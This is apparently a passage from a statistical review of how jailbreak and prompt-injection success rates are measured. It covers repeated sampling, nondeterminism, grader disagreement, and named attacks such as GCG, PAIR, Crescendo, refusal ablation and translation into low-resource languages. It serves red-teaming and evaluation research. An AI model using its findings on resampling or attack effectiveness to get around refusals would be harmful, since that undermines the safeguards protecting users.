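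Real attackers don't limit themselves to one try, and resampling takes much less computation than GCG. That is a fair reason to compare the two attacks at equal computation, but the published figures don't make that comparison. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that allowing each attack the same number of responses wouldn't equalize computation either, because some attacks also use other models or long calculations. They recommend stating the budget and, where possible, reporting results at several budgets.

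Requests also differ in difficulty, so the single-try rate doesn't determine the rate over many tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the names ASR@1 and ASR@N for the two, and gives each request its own unknown success probability. With $p$ now varying from request to request, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over requests,

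$$\mathrm{ASR@1}=\mathbb{E}[p],\qquad \mathrm{ASR@}N=1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big].$$

The same ASR@1 can go with very different values of ASR@49, the share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 tries. If ASR@1 is 20%, ASR@49 is close to 100% when every request has a 20% chance per try, but only 20% when a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses per setting and found that, on the 13B model, ASR@1 stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 climbed as the temperature rose. The higher temperatures had raised many requests' chance of success per try from practically zero to a small value, and 49 tries were enough for those requests to succeed at least once.

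A third way of counting is stricter. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request only if every try succeeds, to measure how reliably an attack works. Imagine ten requests with ten tries each. Two requests succeed every time, four succeed once, and four never succeed. The same 100 responses then give three rates:

| What the team counts | What the rate describes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tries | How often one try works | 24% |
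| Requests with at least one success | What a persistent attacker can get | 60% |
| Requests that succeed on every try | What an attacker can rely on | 20% |

Published reports don't always let a reader convert one success rate into another. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses for four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses per prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, but if one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

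### Asking again without an attack

Many tries also make a weak baseline look strong. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, counting a success if any of about 50 tries worked, but they gave the baseline of unmodified requests only one try each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best jailbreak scored 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to that model 50 times each and got 0.83, whereas most of the jailbreaks had scored below 0.6.

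The 0.83 isn't directly comparable with the 0.88, because the team used a different grader. It also set the temperature to 2.0, which is high enough to produce a lot of nonsense. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test under more ordinary conditions, with 50 requests, 100 responses to each and a temperature of 0.8. In their main benchmark, a single response to each unmodified request had produced no successes on this model. With 100 responses, the ASR was 80% according to the classifier from Huang and colleagues' study, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used. It was 50% according to a language-model grader and about 42% according to one researcher's informal reading. The classifier probably counted too many responses as successes in both experiments, but even a rise from zero to about 42% without any attack is large. A new jailbreak scored on its best of 50 tries therefore needs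 to beat the best of 50 responses to the unmodified request.

The number of responses allowed per request can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, another small model. DeepInception wraps the request in a story, and the other attack repeatedly rewords it. DeepInception scored 32% with one response per request, and rewording scored 64% with up to 25. With up to five responses each, DeepInception scored 66% and rewording 16%. The change also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The team also didn't repeat the experiment to see how much the rates vary.

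The same arithmetic applies to current models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports success rates per attempt and per scenario for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking on, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, about 27 would have had one. Comparing the two figures therefore shows something that neither shows alone, which is that the weakness was evidently concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

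A configuration can also look safer by one count and less safe by the other. When the older Claude Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen, turning on thinking raised the share of successful attempts from 6.21% to 7.14% but lowered the number of scenarios with a success from nine to seven out of 14. With so few scenarios, the drop from nine to seven could easily be chance.

Two success rates can be usefully compared even if they measure different quantities, provided the mismatch favours the model that does worse. On a different benchmark, Anthropic points out that a single attempt succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, while 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time. Extra attempts can only raise a success rate, so the mismatch makes Opus 5 look worse than it would with equal attempts. With 15 attempts each, the rates were 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0%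 for Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't make this kind of comparison with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, and an attack developed against a model may work better on it than on others.

### Which requests count as harmful

The choice of requests also changes the quantity that a success rate measures. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories that large AI companies' usage policies restrict. For some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the requests without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found good evidence that this happened because the requests weren't very harmful, not because the models were very unsafe. For example, one request in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid answering it.

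They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, and two were clearly allowed. The other seven were borderline, often because they began with "Can you", so a model could say it was able to help without doing anything forbidden. In the sample responses that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

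Chu and colleagues concluded that political activities had the highest ASR on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 0.80, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. But a model that answered the nine doubtful requests and refused the clear violation would score 90% on this set, and a strict reader of the policy might find no violations at all. A high ASR may therefore reflect the test items, and a second laboratory could reproduce it exactly without learning anything about political misuse. Ten requests judged by one research team are not enough to establish how common this problem is in other test sets.

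Comparisons between categories have a related weakness. If the requests about crime are blatant and those about adult content are mild, the model will appear more vulnerable on adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison when both sets of requests reflect what users really ask, because the rates then describe real use. Common benchmarks differ from what users ask. Kaur found that prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, another widely used set, were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. However, most of those queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send.

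### When one failure is enough

Much red teaming is a search for an existence proof, meaning a single real case of a model doing something it shouldn't. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this work from most of their argument because it doesn't estimate how often such cases occur.

Evidence that a model can be jailbroken at all can have large consequences. In June 2026 US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newly released model, and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic said the report rested only on "verbal evidence", while the administration said it came from a highly credible partner. CNAS recommends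 a standing government process to reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on other models before officials decide how to respond.

After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that doesn't use an attack success rate. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack and how easily they could discover it. A single output, such as one that reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, can justify a higher rating even if the jailbreak is unreliable. This seems right because an attacker needs to find such a flaw only once.

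One failure is weak evidence about the failure rate, though, and can even suggest that the model is safer. Suppose a model fails on one of 520 prompts, and its true failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. We would expect about five failures at the higher rate and two or three at the lower one. By Kaur's formula, a single failure is about seven times as likely under the lower rate. The same failure is strong evidence that the model is capable of the harmful output, provided that the grader rarely raises false alarms. When failures are rare, a run without any is almost no evidence about whether the model is capable of that output.

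Reproducing an existence proof starts with a complete record of the exact messages, the model version, the provider, the settings, any filters and the response. The record must also identify which model answered. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed a separate jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs hadn't come from that model. Fable 5 automatically hands some sensitive requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a user could easily mistake Opus 4.8's answer for Fable 5's. Anthropic also said that the outputs from Fable 5 contained only general, publicly available information. Repeat runs couldn't settle that objection, because it concerns what counts as a success.

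The finding also needs a stated frequency. If a prompt works one time in 20, a second team that tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail. The team would need 59 straight failures before the chance of such a run fell below 5% at that rate. For a success that turned up once in 392 tries, the best estimate of the rate is about 0.26%, and at that rate another 392 tries would have a 37% chance of producing no successes. Without a stated frequency, no number of failed repetitions could contradict the report, so it is not very informative.

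Even many failed attempts to reproduce an attack under the recorded configuration would be evidence only against its claimed success rate. The original harmful output would still have occurred, unless the record was wrong or the output was actually harmless. Failures under another configuration, such as a different provider or a newly added filter, would show only that the attack doesn't transfer to that configuration.

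What the second team measures also depends on whether it resends the successful prompt or repeats the search that found it. Resending tests whether the weakness is still there, while repeating the search tests whether another attacker would be likely to find it. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has completed one trial of the search rather than 100. A second expert who finds nothing in an afternoon has therefore added one failed trial, and the first expert's prompt may still work.

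## Variation between identical runs

If a team switches graders and its ASR moves by five points, the switch may not be the cause, because rerunning the old test might have moved the ASR just as much. The team can attribute a difference to a change of set-up only if it is larger than the variation between identical runs.

### Why an unchanged test gives different results

The most familiar cause is temperature. At temperatures above zero, a target picks its tokens partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Larsen (*The Instability of Safety*, 2025) sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request with five random seeds (numbers that start the random choices) at each of four temperatures. A grader labelled the responses as refusal, partial help or compliance. At a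 temperature of 1.0, between 13% and 24% of requests got more than one label across the five seeds, depending on the model.

Some attacks use a second language model to reword the requests. This adds randomness, so rerunning the whole attack gives more varied results than resending stored prompts.

Identical prompts often give different responses even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 8B gave character-for-character identical responses across all five seeds on 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 18%. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), Qualcomm researchers Monteuuis, Chen and Petit asked two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 harmless questions ten times each at temperature 0. Responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku and 58.5% for Sonnet.

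*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

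A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other users' traffic slightly changes the probabilities the model calculates. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of the response from different text.

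Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a separate test. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, besides batch size, the number and version of the processors also change responses, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

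Changes in wording between runs rarely turn a refusal into compliance, though. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared verdicts on the same prompts under different batch conditions, using three small models. An automated grader changed 0.51% of its safety verdicts. A reviewer read 63 candidate cases and found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Many of the rest were reworded refusals that the grader had misclassified. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the prompts whose scores had changed, 22 changed again on standard software and none did on software that fixes the order of addition. Across 15 models, the automated rate ranged from zero to 2.4%.

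Larsen's figures at temperature 0 are higher, with 5% to 12% of requests getting more than one label. But they include any request whose label differed in any of five runs, with three labels possible. They also include inconsistency from the grader, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0. Of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses, nine still received mixed labels.

### Graders that disagree with themselves

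Setting a language-model grader's temperature to 0 doesn't fully eliminate variation between identical runs, since the grader is subject to the same rounding as the target. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, found that a grader changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) gives the same figure and specifies that both calls received identical input. The grader assessed software that moves databases from one system to another, so the figure may not carry over to safety graders.

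Other graders are more consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two models compare pairs of answers to about 80 prompts, ten times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 76% to 82%, depending on which answer came first.

An overall score can barely change even when many individual verdicts do. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 to choose the better of two stored answers to each of 500 prompts, at temperature 0 and with a fixed model version. Between unchanged runs, the verdict switched between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point. Of the 105 verdicts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled out. Verdicts that started as ties changed 43% of the time, compared with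 about 5% for those that started with a clear winner.

Yorke also told the grader to give its verdict without reasoning first. Only 2% to 7% of outcomes then changed between runs, perhaps because a shorter output leaves less room for rounding differences to grow. However, the grader also declared far more ties, and the experiment does not show that its verdicts were better.

### The variance of a repeated ASR

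The size of the floor depends on how close each prompt is to a coin toss. Let $p_i$ be the probability that prompt $i$ counts as a success in one run, including any randomness in the target, the server and the grader. As with the yes-or-no verdicts in a ring trial, the variance of each prompt's verdict is $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the verdicts are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the total by $N$ to get the ASR divides the variance by $N^2$:

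$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ASR})=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)$$

Suppose each of 100 prompts succeeds 30% of the time. Each prompt's outcome has a variance of $0.3\times0.7=0.21$, so the variance of the ASR is $21/10{,}000$ and its standard error is 4.6 percentage points. Two identical runs could differ by almost 13 points under ISO's rule of 2.8 standard deviations. Suppose instead that 30 prompts always succeed and 70 never do. The expected ASR is still 30%, but each prompt's variance is zero, so every run gives exactly 30%.

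Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives the same formula for ordinary benchmarks and notes that it requires independent randomness for each question. In red teaming, that condition fails if one random choice affects many prompts, for example when an attack generates a single piece of text and adds it to every request. The true variance is then usually larger than the formula gives.

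Nobody knows the $p_i$ in advance, but one repeat is enough for a rough estimate. Two runs disagree on prompt $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. If $D$ is the share of prompts whose verdict changed, the standard error of a single run is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2N}}.$$

If a grader changed 16.2% of its success-or-failure verdicts between identical runs, that alone would give an attack success rate (ASR) measured on 100 stored responses a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

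Verdicts on each prompt give a much more precise estimate of run-to-run variance than the overall ASRs of a few runs. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each, all with a 50% chance of success, and estimated the variance both ways. The estimates from the five overall scores were about 500 times as variable as those from the individual answers. A ring trial with three runs per team should therefore keep every verdict, because three overall ASRs give a poor estimate of repeatability.

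### The error from drawing new prompts

An ASR that never changes between runs can still be a poor guide to other prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. The variance of the score then has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ASR})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}$$

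With one try per prompt, the two parts always add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)/N$, where $\bar p$ is the average success probability. This is the usual formula for the error of a percentage. It gives the same answer for any set of 100 prompts with an expected ASR of 30%, however consistent the individual prompts are:

| 100 prompts with an expected ASR of 30% | Standard error, same prompts again | Standard error, new prompts |
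|---|---|---|
| Each succeeds 30% of the time | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 50 succeed 60% of the time, 50 never | 3.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 30 always succeed, 70 never | 0 points | 4.6 points |

A team that changes its harness and resends the same prompts should compare the change in results with the middle column. The right-hand column is the one to use for claims about harmful requests in general. Wang criticises benchmark authors who base their confidence intervals on repeat runs alone.

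Miller advises against lowering the target's temperature to 0 to reduce noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. If the 100 prompts each succeed 30% of the time, and the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies, then at temperature 0 the model always picks the likelier option and refuses every time. The ASR falls from 30% to 0% with no run-to-run error, even though ordinary users would still see the model comply almost a third of the time.

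### Ten verdicts instead of one

Monteuuis and colleagues tested how much published attack success rates (ASRs) depend on a single run. They used four attacks: Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request; PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to reword the request; and Crescendo, which builds up to the request over several turns. They ran these attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and graded the results with two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier.

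Under the usual rule, one harmful verdict makes an attack a success. When the team required ten harmful verdicts out of ten, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and grader tested. PAIR's ASR fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

The drop in ASR under the ten-verdict rule shows that the grader's verdicts vary on some responses, but it doesn't support the team's conclusion that single-verdict ASRs are biased upwards. If $p$ is the probability that the grader marks a response as harmful, a single-verdict ASR estimates the average of $p$. The ten-verdict rule estimates the average of $p^{10}$, which is lower unless every $p$ is 0 or 1. For example, a response that the grader marks as harmful 90% of the time gets ten harmful verdicts out of ten only 35% of the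 time.

The ten verdicts also seem to test the grader's consistency more than the attack's. Requiring ten verdicts made no difference when the grader's temperature was 0. If the target had written a new response for each verdict, some of those responses would probably have failed, so the grader was apparently judging one response ten times.

The paper's introduction says that raising the grader's temperature from 0 to 1.0 inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points, but its results section reports a fall of 15 to 54 points. The largest fall is Crescendo's, from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule. A fall is mathematically expected under that rule and is not evidence that single-verdict ASRs are inflated.

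The number of prompts is unclear too. The main text mentions a set of ten, while an appendix calculates confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts with five attack seeds each. The four ASRs quoted here are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with ten prompts and five seeds. In that case, the 95% interval around an ASR of 80% runs from about 67% to 89%, compared with 79% to 81% for 1,000 prompts. Most combinations varied by up to 20 points between seeds, which is unremarkable if a single prompt changes the ASR by ten points. The order of the attacks did not change, which is encouraging, but the test was small and used models with fairly weak safety training.

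### Evidence that stable comparison is possible

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, studied whole conversations. Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses one language model (the auditor) to play the user for several turns and another (the grader) to grade the conversation for severity. It produces a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, rather than an ASR. The team ran eight Norwegian scenarios ten times for each combination of target, auditor and grader. The targets included normal models and copies with their ability to refuse removed.

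For the normal models, the score from one run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points. With nine runs, the gap was only 0.9 points. That sounds like rapid convergence, but the nine runs were among the ten that made up the reference. If single runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the average of $k$ of the ten differs from the average of all ten by a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{10}}.$$

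Going from $k=1$ to $k=9$ divides this by exactly nine, whatever $s$ is, so even a very noisy score would have shown the same improvement. The 8.3 points are more informative because, if the errors are roughly normal, they imply that $s$ is about 11 points and that a ten-run average has a standard error of about 3.5. Two models would then have to differ by around ten points before ten runs each could reliably separate them.

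Using more scenarios reduces the variation between runs. In a second experiment with 36 scenarios, Gautam and colleagues report standard deviations between runs of 4.4 and 5.0 points for two sizes of Borealis, a Norwegian model. That is close to what the $1/N$ in the variance formula predicts for a set 4.5 times as large, although the models were different. Borealis beat Google's Gemma 3 by 6 to 14 points at the three larger sizes, which is well beyond the noise if Gemma varies about as much. The 1.4-point gain between the two largest versions of Borealis is within the noise.

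The team also measured how much the score depended on the target, the auditor and the grader. They used partial eta squared, which divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The values were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the grader. These add up to more than 1 because they have different denominators and aren't shares of a whole. Relative to the same unexplained variation, the target accounted for about three times as much variation as either the auditor or the grader.

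Including models altered so that they cannot refuse could have exaggerated the target's importance, but separate analyses of the normal and altered models gave similar results. Differences between targets can therefore be detected despite variation from the rest of the set-up. The auditor and grader still affect results enough that a comparison needs to keep both the same.

### How many runs a claim needs

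Suppose a team wants to compare two models, or two set-ups, on the same $N$ prompts. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. If a share $D$ of verdicts changes between unchanged runs of either one, Miller's sample-size formula, without its term for new prompts, gives the number of runs for each:

$$K\approx\frac{7.85\,D}{N\delta^2}$$

For 100 prompts, the requirements are:

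| Verdicts that change on an unchanged rerun | To detect 10 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 run | 2 runs | 10 runs |
| 20% | 2 runs | 7 runs | 40 runs |
| 42% (every prompt succeeds 30% of the time) | 4 runs | 14 runs | 83 runs |

Detecting a fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 15% to 5% between model versions takes at most two runs of each. Small differences between very safe models are much harder to detect. Telling an ASR of 2% from one of 1% could take 24 runs, or 2,400 attempts, per model.

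If a claim is meant to cover new prompts, repeated runs on the same prompts soon stop helping. In one of Miller's examples, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, while unlimited answers cut it by two thirds, and only more prompts can reduce the rest.

Claims about a single prompt need the most repeats. Estimating a success probability near 50% to within ten points takes about 96 tries. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because the majority label among three samples matched the majority label among all 20 for 95% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Three samples are enough to find a model's usual response, but a model that complies with a prompt 40% of the time would still usually count as refusing.

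## Changing the grader while the responses stay the same

If a team regrades a target's stored responses with a different grader, any change in the ASR comes from the new grader or from the graders' randomness. Several teams published such experiments in 2026, and the effects ranged from almost nothing to a near-complete reversal of the verdicts.

### What each kind of grader decides

Wan and colleagues describe a response in which a model agreed to provide bomb-making instructions and then gave a recipe for a sauce. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on whether the grader checks for refusal or for harmful information.

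A keyword rule checks only whether a response contains a refusal phrase, so a harmless answer such as a sauce recipe would normally count as a successful attack. The 37 refusal phrases that Wan and colleagues used include "never", "is not" and "Hello!", so a full set of harmful instructions that contains the word "never" counts as a refusal. However, keyword rules take little compute and always produce the same result for the same text.

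Most safety classifiers check whether a text is unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 reads the request and the response. OpenAI's moderation service, as Wan and colleagues used it, read only the response and compared it with a fixed list of categories that includes violence, hate and self-harm but not misinformation. OpenAI warns in its guide that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. HarmBench's classifier instead checks whether the response is an unambiguous example of the behaviour that the attacker requested.

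The prompt determines what a language-model grader measures. Wan and colleagues tested four published grading prompts with GPT-4o. The shortest contains only the response and an instruction to rate its harmfulness from 1 to 5. Another includes both the request and the response and sets rules, for example that vague or very short answers don't count and that a request for a program requires actual code.

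People can judge whether an output could cause harm, but they also need a criterion. Wan, who labelled the responses for the study, used one that depended on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, it was enough for the model to agree and provide steps, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the text had to be plausibly harmful, so obvious jokes didn't count. The sauce recipe failed because it didn't carry out the request. Human graders are also limited by what they know. A programmer can tell whether code would run, but may believe an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

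| Grader | Question it answers | A mistake it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Did the model refuse? | Counts irrelevant or garbled text as a success |
| Safety classifier | Is the text unsafe? | Flags a refusal that mentions bombs |
| HarmBench's classifier | Did the model do what the attacker asked? | Misses fake news and fake reviews |
| Language model | Whatever its prompt asks | Applies a vague prompt in its own way |
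| Person | Could the output cause harm? | Accepts a false claim that is hard to check |

Many researchers choose a grader without saying which question they want to answer. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model.

### Garak's detectors against a language model

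In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the graders in Garak, Nvidia's scanner. They ran attacks from 25 of its categories against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. They repeated each scan three times at temperature 0, which gave about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. Garak's own detectors, 82% of which follow fixed rules, graded every pair. Grok 4.1, a language model given one general rubric for all categories, graded the same pairs.

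The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in Misleading, and exceeded 50% in six categories. The 5% threshold is low, because some graders change more than 5% of their verdicts between identical runs. Randomness in Grok's verdicts could therefore explain some of the 22 cases, but it is unlikely to explain the six above 50%.

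As with identical runs, changes in opposite directions cancel out in the ASR. If the new grader adds successes on a share $a$ of responses and removes them on a share $b$, then

$$D=a+b,\qquad \Delta\mathrm{ASR}=a-b.$$

A disagreement of 10% can move the ASR by ten points or leave it unchanged.

Erez and colleagues had a third language model, GPT-5.2, check each response in the 22 categories, without seeing the earlier verdicts, to find out which grader was right. Garak's detectors agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time, and Grok agreed 89% of the time. These "accuracies" measure agreement with another language model. The paper's first author labelled 200 responses by hand, and GPT-5.2 matched 93% of the labels. In ten of the 14 mismatches, GPT-5.2 counted the response as a successful attack and the author didn't. Seven of those ten came from two categories, Encoding and ANSI Escape. The hand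 labels averaged fewer than ten per category, so the overall comparison is much better supported than the result for any one category.

| Attack category | Garak's detector agrees with GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 agrees with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
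| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The detector's 2% accuracy in the Misleading category is far worse than chance on a yes-or-no question, and reversing every verdict would raise it to 98%. The detector and GPT-5.2 were probably applying opposite criteria, or the labels were reversed. In the Topic category, both graders did little better than chance, so the definition of success may be unclear.

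Garak's detectors did better than Grok in the last four categories in the table. Some of these attacks try to make the model output an exact string, such as a terminal control code, which a fixed rule can match reliably. Accuracy therefore peaked at 89.9% when Grok replaced the detectors in 17 categories, and fell to 89.3% when it replaced them in all 22. The peak is slightly inflated because the team used the same data to choose the order of replacement and to measure accuracy.

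Erez and colleagues also draw error bars of up to 33 points around some ASRs. Each bar extends above and below the ASR by the share of verdicts on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. Switching between those two graders could change the ASR by at most that much, and only if every disagreement went the same way.

### Eight graders on the same responses

Wan and colleagues compared more graders and had many more human labels. They sent 520 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B using two attacks, GCG and refusal-direction ablation, which alters the model's internal activity to suppress refusals. Eight graders judged all 2,080 responses. Wan labelled the 1,040 GCG responses and found 48 successes.

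| Grader | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Missed successes | False successes | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Keyword rule | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
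| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and $p_e$ is the share expected if the two graders kept their observed success rates but gave verdicts independently. OpenAI's service matched the human labels on 92.3% of responses, but because both graders marked about 95% of responses as failures, they would match on 90.3% by chance. That gives a κ of $(0.923-0.903)/(1-0.903)$, or 0.21.

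All eight graders agreed on 89% of the responses, rejecting 918 and accepting ten. But they disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 human-labelled successes. When successes are rare, graders can therefore have a high overall agreement rate and still disagree on most of them.

A grader can produce the correct ASR even when many of its verdicts are wrong. Grading with GPT-4o on the 1–5 scale gave an ASR of 4.6% across both models, the same as the human labels, but only because it missed 16 of the 48 successes and counted 16 failures as successes.

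A grader that gives scores also needs a cutoff. On the 1–5 scale, Wan and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as a success, which gave the 4.6% ASR. Some researchers count only the maximum score. Applying that rule to the same scores cut the ASR to 1.3% and κ to 0.31, since about 34 responses that scored at least 3 but less than 5 no longer counted as successes. On the 0–10 scale, changing the cutoff moved the ASR only between 5.6% and 6.2%, because most scores were near 0 or 10. A paper that reports the grader but not the cutoff could therefore leave out the more important choice.

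The human labels come from one person, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round. Another annotator could reasonably label some responses differently. The error counts and κ depend on these labels, but the spread of ASRs from 1.9% to 7.7% does not.

### Which rankings survive

Every grader in Wan and colleagues' study ranked refusal-direction ablation above GCG, but the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the grader. No plausible mistake by any of these graders could hide a difference that large.

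Comparisons between the two models were much less stable. Under GCG, the human labels showed little difference between them, and six graders put them within one point of each other. Of the other two graders, HarmBench's classifier made Llama 2 look weaker (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's service made Llama 3 look weaker (7.7% against 3.5%). After Wan and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard of evidence as the number of tests grows, only the OpenAI gap remained significant ($p=0.03$).

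The gap was statistically significant but misleading. OpenAI's service flagged 40 of Llama 3's responses, but only six were successes according to the human labels. The keyword rule identified 32 of the other 34 as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and weapons. The service found almost the same number of real successes on both models, seven on Llama 2 and six on Llama 3. A significance test can rule out chance as the cause of a gap, but not grading errors caused by the way one model phrases its refusals. In the variance model with crossed factors, such errors are part of the interaction between target and grader.

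Nguyen and colleagues found that rankings of attacks can change too. They tested eight attacks on three small models, with 50 requests each. The attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first under a keyword rule (96.0%) and last under a language model using the StrongREJECT rubric (2.7%). The team examined 50 of the attack's final responses from Vicuna, and 31 merely translated the request back into English, with neither a refusal phrase nor any help for the attacker.

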